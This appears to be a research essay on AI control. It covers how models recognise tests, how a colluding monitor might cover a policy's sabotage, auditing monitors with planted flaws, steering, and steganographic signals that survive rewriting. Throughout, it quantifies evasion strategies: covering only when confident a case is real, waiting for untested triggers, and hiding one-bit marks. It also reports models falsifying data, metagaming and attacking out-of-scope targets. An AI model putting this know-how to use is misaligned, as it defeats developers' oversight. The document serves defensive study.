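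The most recent figures come from models' reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using 54,218 coding tasks from the company's internal traffic. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new last turn for every conversation, with the earlier turns unchanged and another model imitating the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which several models had produced.

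Both models faced the same tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap between them. Astra may notice more, write down more of what it notices, or take more steps that expose the simulation. The simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI showed Sol the real and simulated versions side by side, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra might do better at this.

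Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Test awareness that the models stated therefore does not explain the improvement, though awareness that they left out of their reasoning still could.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of evaluation awareness in six scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at very high effort. Apollo could not make the comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. In one of the scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were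 not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model's awareness was high and testing lasted only three days.

Anthropic has reported similar results, mostly without comparable numbers. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic said the model mentions being tested significantly more often than prior models did.

### Awareness that models keep out of their reasoning

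Counting how often models mention a test gives only a minimum for how often they recognise one. Li and colleagues point out that models which do not reason before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time, but do not clearly behave as though they were unaware. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness significant and said the model did not always voice it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned its awareness in about 1% of conversation turns, and that its internal activity suggested unmentioned awareness in another 6.5%. On those figures, reading the output alone would miss about six in every seven cases.

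The share that goes unmentioned can also grow during training. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or check its work, beyond the information given in the task. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. This stage was meant only to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training.

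Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, but metagaming increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. A more likely explanation is that thinking about the grader helps a model earn rewards, and the habit then spreads to other situations.

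Later training had very different effects in different scenarios. In one that pushed o3 to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

The large fall has two possible explanations. The model may have learnt to behave well for its own sake and so no longer needed to think about the grader, or it may have learnt to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. If the second explanation is right, training lowered measured awareness but not real awareness, and later models could become more aware while appearing less so. Noticing a test may also take so little thought that a model doesn't need to write anything down, and OpenAI reports that Astra can do much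 more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

Spoken rates can also overstate a model's ability to recognise tests, because a model that writes out more of its passing thoughts will mention tests more often. The rise in these rates from Sol to Astra is therefore weaker evidence of growing ability than the AUROCs are, since a model cannot raise its AUROC by rating everything as a likely test.

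### A suspicion can be wrong

The original coding traffic in OpenAI's simulation came from real work, yet the reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 0.76% of cases. Models can also recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that recognises an alignment test but concludes that it must follow every instruction to pass, when the tester wanted it to refuse the dangerous ones.

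If tests are rare, even an accurate model will be wrong most of the times it suspects one. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cases are tests, and the model suspects 90% of the tests and 10% of the real cases. It will suspect 9 tests and 99 real cases, so only about 8% of its suspicions will be correct.

Such mistakes can be dangerous in a policy. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, noted that in earlier security incidents other developers' models had acted outside their permitted scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. In the institute's exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it still attacked out-of-bounds targets in some runs. The institute could not tell how far this reasoning influenced the attacks.

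A colluding monitor loses very little when it mistakes real use for a test, because it just reports honestly and misses one chance to cover for the policy. How often it mistakes a test for real use matters more. In the example above, the model takes 892 cases to be real, and only one of them is a test.

### From policies to monitors

Almost all of these results concern policies. Apollo's 41.1%, for instance, comes from scenarios built to tempt a model while it carries out a task, so it cannot be applied to a monitor that judges finished work.

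EvalDetectBench comes closest to the monitor's position, because its models read finished transcripts, many of them written by other models. They could often recognise a test they had taken no part in. Their AUROCs allow a rough estimate of how often a monitor could cover for the policy if it did so only when confident that a case was real. The estimate assumes that the scores for tests and for real cases follow bell curves of equal width, and that the monitor sets its cut-off so that it mistakes only 1% of tests for real use. It could then cover in about 9% of real cases at an AUROC of 0.76, and in about 28% at 0.89. At either AUROC, it would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 independent tests without mistaking any for real use, so an AUROC well short of perfect may be enough for a patient colluder.

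A real monitor may well do worse at recognising tests. Li and colleagues asked their models directly whether a transcript came from a test, and regard the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Their tests also included well-known benchmarks, which are probably easier to recognise than a single flaw planted in otherwise real code.

More fundamentally, Li and colleagues measured only whether a model could tell that another model was being tested, whereas a monitor has to work out whether it is being tested itself. Either the policy or the monitor can be tested without the other. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools during evaluations and training runs as well as in ordinary use, so a monitor may correctly conclude that the policy is in a test while the developer is relying on the monitor's verdict. A developer can also plant a flaw in a transcript from real work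 to test only the monitor.

The monitor and the policy also have different clues. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in how the simulated systems responded. A monitor that only reads a transcript cannot test the systems by trying commands, but it sees the whole episode at once, often including the policy's chain of thought, as OpenAI's monitor for Astra does. If the policy has written that its surroundings look simulated, the monitor can read that without needing the skill to notice it independently.

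Being a copy of the policy seems to help a monitor little in telling a test from real use. Li and colleagues had six models rate one another's transcripts from real use on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (test). The average rating was 0.498 for transcripts from the judge's own family and 0.521 for the rest. Which model wrote a transcript mattered more, and all six judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

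Metagaming probably carries over most directly to monitors. Developers who train a monitor by rewarding correct verdicts give it the same reason to think about its grader that o3 had. A model can also metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. A colluding monitor could instead estimate whether anyone is likely to check a particular verdict, and a low AUROC for telling tests from real use would not show that it was unable to do so.

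## What planted test cases can still prove

Developers can use planted test cases to audit a monitor. A developer puts flaws into some of the changes that the monitor reviews, keeps a private list of them and compares the monitor's verdicts with the list. If a colluding monitor mistakes a planted flaw for one of the policy's and approves it, the developer can catch the monitor without ever finding a real act of sabotage.

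### How many cases an audit needs

Let f be the probability that a colluding monitor takes a planted case for real and covers it up. If the cases are independent, the monitor survives m of them with probability

(1 − f)^m

For a 95% chance of catching the monitor, the developer needs 5 planted cases if f is 0.5, 59 if f is 0.05 and 299 if f is 0.01. When f is small, the number is close to 3/f, so a monitor that halves its f roughly doubles the number of cases the developer needs but does not defeat the audit.

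f depends on the monitor's caution as well as its skill. A monitor can make f as small as it likes by covering only when the signs of real use are very strong, but it then covers for the policy less often too.

Extra cases help much less if they all resemble one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the developer's cases share a giveaway that the monitor can detect, which makes f zero, and that f is otherwise 0.05. The chance of catching the monitor with 59 cases is then about 76% instead of 95%, and no number of cases can raise it above 80%. Adding cases from a second team that uses a different method may help more than adding another thousand from the first.

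### Why rare sabotage helps the developer

Before it looks at any detail of a flaw, a careful monitor should consider how common planted flaws are. In terms of odds,

odds that the flaw is real = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the details are if the flaw is real than if the developer planted it. If planted flaws outnumber real ones 100 to 1, the monitor needs details that are 100 times likelier under "real" just to reach even odds. To be 99% sure, it needs a ratio of 9,900.

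Planting 100 flaws for every real one would require relatively few planted cases, because only acts of sabotage count as real flaws here, and they appear to be rare. In the simulated coding tasks described earlier, OpenAI flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218, or about 1 in 1,600. If sabotage were that common, a developer could reach 100 to 1 by adding planted cases equal to about 6% of the normal workload. Sabotage is probably rarer, since OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour in such traffic to overeagerness and loose readings of instructions.

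Planting flaws works even if the monitor doesn't know what share of the flaws are planted. If it underestimates the share, it covers up flaws too readily and the developer soon catches it, and if it overestimates it, it hardly ever covers any up.

However, planting many tests for every real case does not help if the tests look nothing like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whole conversations as real traffic or evaluations. It wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, and recognised 99.99% of conventional tests designed to tempt a model into scheming. A verdict of "real" was therefore more than 9,000 times more likely for a real conversation than for one of these tests. Even with 100 such tests for every real case, that verdict would be right about 99% of the time.

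The same detector flagged 5.12% of conversations that Williams and colleagues had simulated from real ones, almost the same share as for real traffic. A verdict of "real" is therefore about equally likely whether a conversation is real or simulated. If simulated cases outnumbered real ones 100 to 1, the odds against a case being real would still be about 100 to 1 after the monitor's verdict.

### What better discrimination costs

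Write g for the probability that the monitor covers up a real flaw, and suppose the developer plants R flaws for every real one. For each real flaw that comes up, the monitor covers g real flaws and R × f planted ones on average. It therefore covers, on average,

g / (R × f)

real flaws before it covers a planted one and exposes itself.

For a monitor that mistakes 1% of tests for real use, the earlier estimate of g was about 9% at an AUROC of 0.76 and 28% at 0.89. With equal numbers of real and planted flaws, the monitor would cover about 9 real flaws at the lower AUROC, or 28 at the higher, before exposing itself by covering a planted one. The developer can offset the monitor's improvement by planting three times as many flaws. With 100 planted flaws for every real one, the first flaw the monitor covers is a planted one 78% of the time, even at the higher AUROC.

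The protection weakens only as fast as the ratio of g to f grows, and a developer can restore it by increasing the number of planted cases in proportion. Someone has to write and review the extra cases and make sure that no planted flaw reaches users.

### Honest mistakes and patient colluders

Honest monitors also miss flaws. Suppose an honest monitor overlooks 20% of planted flaws because they are hard to spot. A colluding monitor of equal skill, with f at 0.05, overlooks the same 20% and covers up 5% of the rest, so it approves 24% in all. It is only 1.2 times as likely as the honest monitor to approve a planted flaw, so a single approval is weak evidence of collusion.

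The developer needs about 1,160 planted cases instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 24%, and only a 5% chance of accusing an honest monitor. The developer must also know an honest monitor's rate in advance, but may have no version of the same model known to be honest.

If a developer plants only flaws that any competent monitor would find, the monitor could guess that they were planted, because a capable policy would be unlikely to write such obvious flaws. Under Rivera and colleagues' strict count, a single approval is strong evidence of collusion if the monitor's reasoning identifies the flaw, but this evidence appears only when the monitor writes down what it recognises.

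A monitor that covers up flaws only when it is very confident they are real is even harder to catch. Suppose the monitor with an AUROC of 0.89 is so cautious that f is 1 in 10,000. On the same bell-curve assumptions, it would still cover up about 2.4% of real flaws. If the developer plants 1,000 flaws while the policy writes 50, the monitor has a 90% chance of passing the audit and a 70% chance of covering up at least one real flaw. A single cover-up is enough to let through a flaw like the one in the password-reset page. The developer would need about 30,000 planted cases for a 95% chance of catching the monitor.

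Planted cases, however many there are, cannot catch a monitor that waits for a trigger none of them contains, because f is then exactly zero. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They found no sabotage of safety research by any of the four models they tested, but they note that a model might sabotage only when it is very confident of escaping detection, or wait for a trigger they did not test.

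### Whether staged cases can look real

Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also measured how realistic their tests were. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the software that the tested model tries to operate. Petri's sessions can look fake because the model playing the user may invent suspiciously convenient tools. They therefore reconstructed the tools and request format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by inspecting the requests it sends.

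For comparison, they collected real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and staged the same tasks in their simulator. Three of the four models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, each saw a real and a staged session side by side and had to say which was the test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time.

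The OpenAI simulation reuses more of the original material because it replaces only the last turn of a real conversation. When Williams and colleagues developed the method for coding tasks, they gave the model that imitates the software tools the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. Without these resources, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

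With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure for Astra was 42.6%, as reported earlier. A stronger judge may be part of the reason, but the model that wrote the simulated turns had also changed.

A side-by-side test measures something close to an AUROC. A judge that is fooled 42.6% of the time is right 57.4% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. The bell-curve assumptions then give a rough idea of what realism is worth to a developer:

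| Test material | Judge | AUROC | Real flaws covered if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalDetectBench transcripts | Best of 12 models | 0.89 | 28% |
| EvalDetectBench transcripts | Weakest of 12 models | 0.76 | 9% |
| UK institute's staged coding sessions | Claude Opus 4.5 preview | about 0.62 | 3% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding sessions | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.57 | 2% |
| Tests identical to real use | Any | 0.50 | 1% |

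By this estimate, going from EvalDetectBench to OpenAI's simulated sessions helps the developer as much as planting 14 times as many cases.

However, the two realistic sets consist of ordinary tasks. When Souly and colleagues staged opportunities for sabotage instead, all three models could tell the sessions from real ones. The models' reasoning often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, which the real sessions lacked. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from awareness caused by the task itself. Their simulator mostly removed the first kind but left the second.

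Planted sabotage can look unusual, but this may help a colluding monitor less than it seems, because the monitor has to tell it from real sabotage, which would look unusual too. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about policies, arguing that tasks that appear in both tests and real use should raise the same suspicion in both. No study has compared planted with real sabotage, because researchers have no collection of real cases to use.

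Tests for monitors are also easier to stage, because a developer can plant a flaw in a session from real work and leave the rest unchanged. The monitor may still recognise the test if the developer's flaws are cruder than the policy's.

Planted tests also have to be updated constantly to stay realistic. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result from the institute, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

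### Steering a monitor to treat tests as real

A developer could try to suppress the monitor's awareness of the test instead of making the test more realistic. In this technique, called steering, the developer finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates tests from real use, then pushes the activity towards "real use" while the monitor reviews a planted case. If steering raised f from 1% to 10%, the developer would need 29 planted cases instead of 299.

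In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues tried steering a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model added type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. It treated any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. The researchers derived a steering direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. Steering the model towards real use made it add type hints less often.

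Donnelly and colleagues made the problem harder by building a model that detects from a prompt's content whether it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing this in its reasoning, so the sign showed when the model had recognised a test without saying so.

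Steering towards real use worked unevenly. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 0.2%. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which the model almost always recognised as a test, the share fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Steering therefore helped least where the test was easiest to recognise, where a developer most needs it.

Telling the model in its instructions that the session was not an evaluation worked much better, bringing the share below 1% on every set. But the model had no reason to doubt this, whereas a colluding monitor would, especially if developers routinely included the same statement in tests.

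Steering can also damage the model. Heidari and colleagues rebuilt Hua's direction in other models and found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty answers at some settings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares several steering methods and reports that side effects, mainly less fluent and less relevant answers, generally grow with the intended effect.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that steering modestly reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the direction of steering, the model called either almost everything or almost nothing a test. A developer who wants the monitor to mistake a planted case for a real one can accept a monitor that calls almost nothing a test, provided the steering does not also make it worse at finding flaws.

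When a steered monitor approves a planted flaw, it may be covering for the policy or it may no longer see the flaw. Tests on policies have a similar ambiguity. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering away from test awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks, but the effects differed between models. One useful check is to steer the monitor equally hard in a random direction. If it misses just as many flaws, the original steering probably impaired it rather than revealing collusion.

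Monitors may pose a further problem because their job is to evaluate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that pushing Qwen3-32B towards test awareness with Hua's direction in rare cases led the model to claim that its task was to administer an evaluation. If the direction partly represents evaluation in general, pushing a monitor away from it could interfere with the monitor's understanding of its own role. Nobody appears to have tested this.

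Despite these problems, steering can show that a model's good test results depend partly on its awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model's results then moved back towards those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

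### Reading a clean record

OpenAI's honeypot evaluation of Astra shows how hard a perfect result is to interpret. It uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that was easier to break into but outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same evaluation.

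One explanation is that Astra learned to respect limits. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but says it did not build honeypot training environments to target this evaluation, so Astra may have applied what it learned in the other tasks.

Astra may instead have recognised the trap. OpenAI found much more reasoning about graders and oversight in this evaluation than in its simulated coding traffic. Most of Astra's reasoning of this kind was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built. Sol attacked anyway, so mentioning the trap does not guarantee restraint. Astra could still have recognised the trap without writing that down, and developers cannot yet check this reliably. When Donnelly and colleagues used internal activity to predict which answers would contain the section sign, their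 best linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.66 across four sets of prompts.

A clean record in one test also does not guarantee good behaviour in a similar one. In the UK institute's simulated exercises, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted services in unusually difficult tasks is limited evidence about other situations.

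Testing a monitor with planted flaws raises the same difficulty as testing a policy with a honeypot. If a monitor reports all of 299 planted flaws, the developer can be 95% confident that f, the probability that it covers up a planted flaw, is below 1%. But the developer wants to know g, the probability that it covers up a real flaw, which the audit doesn't measure. If the flaws are as easy to recognise as planted as the tests in EvalDetectBench were to recognise as tests for the best model, a monitor with this record could still cover up 28% of real flaws. If they are as realistic as OpenAI's simulated sessions, the figure is about 2%.

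## Hidden messages and the defence of rewriting text

A developer can use planted flaws to catch a colluding monitor only if the monitor cannot tell them from the policy's own flaws. A secret mark would let the monitor tell them apart even if it had no skill at recognising tests. The policy would mark the flaws that the monitor is supposed to overlook, and the planted flaws would lack the mark. Hiding such a mark in ordinary-looking text is steganography, and the rewriting defence is meant to remove the mark.

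### The prisoners' problem

*Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) describes the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984, as the usual illustration of steganography. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange. An encrypted letter would make the warden suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. In monitor collusion, the policy and the monitor are the prisoners and the developer is the warden.

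Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test between two explanations of a letter, one innocent and one not. He measured the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy between ordinary text and text with a message:

D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that an ordinary writer produces the text x, Q(x) is the probability that a writer with a hidden message produces it, and the sum runs over all possible texts.

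Suppose that ordinary writers use a certain word in 60% of the places where it would fit, and that writers with a hidden message use it in 50%. The relative entropy for one such place is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.03 bits.

If half of all texts hide a message, a warden who sees only one such place can judge correctly at most 55% of the time. Evidence from independent places adds up, so over 100 of them the relative entropy is 2.9 bits, and a warden who counts how often the word appears can judge correctly about 84% of the time.

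If the relative entropy between the distributions of ordinary text and text with hidden messages is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no detector that sees only the text can do better than chance, however much computing power it has. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call such methods perfectly secure.

### What the theorem assumes

This result applies to any detector, including future ones, but it depends on several assumptions that may not be true of a policy and its monitor.

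The sender and receiver of a hidden message share a secret key that the warden does not have. Two copies of one model have much in common, but the developer also has their weights and can run a third copy. If the code is in the weights, the third copy has it too. The secret is then much less secure than a random key, because it stays hidden only if the developer cannot extract it and the third copy does not reveal it.

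In Cachin's basic method, the sender must also know the probabilities of ordinary text to match them. Cachin included a universal method that doesn't require this knowledge. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* describes later methods that don't require it either, but they have a weaker guarantee that no detector with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish their output from ordinary text. The assumption therefore matters less to the sender than it first seems.

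The warden, who checks text for hidden messages, needs a sample of innocent text for comparison. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this requirement is circular when the text is a model's own reasoning. To collect innocent examples, a developer must already know which ones contain hidden messages. Examples from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies so much between models.

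Cachin's warden is also passive: he reads the letters but does not change them. A developer who rewrites the policy's text is an active warden, so a perfectly hidden message may still be easy to destroy. The theorem covers only what the text reveals, so if the monitor acts on the message, the developer may still learn something from the monitor's behaviour.

### What a purpose-built program can hide

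In 2022, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed how to use minimum entropy coupling to achieve perfect security with text from a language model. A coupling links two random quantities, here the encrypted message and the text, without changing how often each of their values occurs. A minimum entropy coupling links them as tightly as possible. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives the central theorem that the perfectly secure methods that convey the most information about the message are exactly those based on such a coupling.

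In the earlier example, a sender who uses the word in 50% of places can convey a full bit with each choice, but leaves a trace because the word's natural rate is 60%. Keeping to the natural rate leaves no trace, and over a long text the sender can still convey up to 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits per choice. Perfect security therefore reduces the amount the sender can convey by only about 3%.

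A program that runs a language model can read the exact probability of every possible next word, but a model that is simply writing an answer has no such program to help it. Roger and Greenblatt list other advantages of human-written programs: they can do long calculations before choosing a word, the sender and receiver can agree on a method and its settings in advance, and the designers can spend hundreds of hours on experiments. A coding agent might be able to write and run such a program itself, but the developer could see this in its command log.

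The mathematics therefore proves that undetectable messages are possible, but not that any policy can send one.

### What models can hide unaided

In early experiments, researchers had to teach models to hide information. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to conceal one step of its reasoning in a code they had designed. The model then gave answers that matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered without intermediate reasoning. Even with 2,000 examples, it failed to use the code accurately in two of six training runs.

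In their 2024 work on secret collusion, Motwani and colleagues got models to use explicit codes. The same year, Yohan Mathew and colleagues trained models against an overseer, and hidden messages emerged without anyone supplying a code. According to Anwar and colleagues' review, leading models could reason in simple codes by 2025 when instructed to, but became worse at it as the text grew longer or more complex. Another study from 2025 found that models penalised for using certain expressions in their reasoning learned to replace them with others, even in cases they had not trained on. In 2026, Anwar and colleagues still considered these abilities "nascent", and trained or simulated hidden reasoning for their own experiments.

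Most of these studies counted a success when the receiver recovered the message, so a failure could be the sender's in hiding it or the receiver's in reading it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) measured hiding and reading separately. Three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote 7,200 texts using six hiding rules supplied by the researchers. A conventional program then checked, independently of the receiving model, whether each message could be reconstructed from the text.

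The receiver missed the message in 168 texts that contained it. This is only 2.3% of the total, but the program checks a fixed list of patterns and may miss messages too. The researchers had to extend the list after looking at the texts, because 706 of them carried the message in a form the rules had not spelled out, which an inspector looking only for the expected form would have missed. Gemini wrote 675 of these 706 texts.

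The receivers differed far more than the overall totals suggest. On 158 texts that all three models read, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini may be the best reader, but it also wrote 153 of these texts, so some of its advantage may come from reading its own work. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but the second would be worrying for copy monitors.

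Most of the difficulty lay in finding the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini recovered the message in 16 of 72 test cases with only the original instructions, but in all 72 when Tailor and colleagues gave it the correct symbols. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 where to look raised the number of messages it recovered from 5 to 57 out of 72. If the policy is already a competent sender, a developer could therefore make hidden messages possible just by upgrading the monitor.

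These are still small models, and they had been told the rule. The results show how well models can carry out a code, but not whether they can agree on one without help, as a policy and its monitor would have to.

### Hiding reasoning is harder than hiding a signal

The most demanding recent test comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model had to secretly solve a maths problem while doing an unrelated programming task, and hide the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to solve, so that it could not solve them without written reasoning.

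Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved the problems undetected. Sol almost always failed some problems that it usually solved when they were its main task. Astra solved those, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task needs inside ordinary, unrelated text.

This is good evidence about long hidden calculations, but weak evidence about short signals. A policy may only have to convey a yes or no to get a flaw covered up, and that doesn't require hiding 1,000 tokens of reasoning from the developer.

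The system card also contains some evidence on smaller messages. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, but Astra usually hid them in more conspicuous places than Sol did. Astra was caught more often, which OpenAI attributes to worse hiding rather than less intent to hide. Because Astra is the more capable model, this result counts against the premise that such abilities rise with general capability. It is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one task and Astra may not have been hiding the figures as well as it could.

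### How much survives rewriting

Roger and Greenblatt tested the rewriting defence by measuring how much of a known message survived it. An encoding program hid a random string of bits in an answer, GPT-3.5 rephrased the answer, and a decoding program tried to recover the string. They wrote both programs themselves, calling language models where useful, because they wanted senders stronger than the models of 2023.

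If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction f of attempts, they estimate the information that gets through as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

For example, a 4-bit message has 16 possible values. A decoder that guesses at random will be right one time in 16, and the formula gives zero. If a decoder is right half the time, about 1 bit gets through.

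After rewriting, the amount of hidden information was almost always below 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This figure is an average for the best methods the researchers had built, although people sometimes describe it as a bound, and the experiment does not rule out a better method. The figure also depends on the test conditions, in which the rewriter saw the original question and kept only what was relevant to it, and a second check penalised answers that looked abnormal.

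The defence somewhat reduced the quality of answers. On mathematics questions, the rewritten answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. On a more varied set of requests, rewriting lowered performance by 8%.

Roger and Greenblatt concluded that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. That is plausible, since a model that hides its reasoning has to store many intermediate results, but monitor collusion requires much less hidden information.

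### Why a small leak matters

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 2-kilobyte text could carry 6 bits, enough to distinguish 64 messages. A signal meaning "cover for this one" needs only one bit. Over a long coding session, the policy could send 300 bits in 100 kilobytes of text at the same rate.

The spare bits can make the signal more reliable. Suppose that the monitor reads all the surviving bits correctly and that the pair treat one particular pattern as the mark. A text without a deliberate mark will show that pattern by chance once in 2 cases if one bit survives, and once in 64 if six do. The monitor covers up a planted flaw only when this happens, so the formula from the discussion of planted tests gives the number of cases a developer needs:

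| Bits that survive | Chance that an unmarked text appears marked | Planted cases for a 95% chance of catching the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

Except at the very top of the table, each bit that the rewriter removes roughly halves the number of planted cases needed. Rewriting therefore makes planted tests more effective, so it can be worthwhile even if it leaves room for a one-bit message.

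But the average number of bits that get through a rewriter can hide a dangerous case. A 2-bit message that always gets through and a 30-bit message that gets through one time in 12 both convey about 2 bits on average. With the 30-bit message, the monitor would cover up only one real flaw in 12, but it would mistake a planted flaw for a marked one only about once in a billion cases, so planted tests would almost never catch it. It would report the other 11 flaws honestly, which would expose the policy but make the monitor look trustworthy. A developer judging a rewriter as a defence against collusion should therefore measure how often false marks appear as well as the average number of bits.

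### Why a small signal is unreliable

The table assumes that the monitor reads every surviving bit correctly. A more realistic monitor would miss some marks and see others that aren't there. Suppose it finds 1,000 serious flaws, of which the policy planted and marked 50, and correctly judges whether a flaw is marked 90% of the time. It covers up 45 of the policy's flaws and reports the other 5. It also covers up 95 accidental flaws that it mistakes for marked ones. About two-thirds of its cover-ups therefore do nothing to help the policy, and each of them gives the developer another chance to notice that something is wrong.

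The policy also cannot see the rewritten text, so it must decide whether to plant the flaw without confirmation that the mark survived. If an unprotected flaw would lead the developer to shut the policy down, a 10% chance of losing the mark may be enough to deter the attempt.

Models may be worse at reading a bare signal than their scores on longer messages suggest. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that one character of the hidden message changed. Gemini still returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in only four. But when the researchers replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini probably reads part of the message and fills in the rest with a familiar word. Guessing this way helps with words but not with a yes-or-no mark, because both answers are equally natural.

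None of this matters if the monitor can work out what the policy wants without a signal, as a copy might.

### What the rewriter has to be

A rewriter must preserve everything the monitor needs for its review and remove anything else the policy could use as a signal. It must also lack either the tendency or the ability to help the policy.

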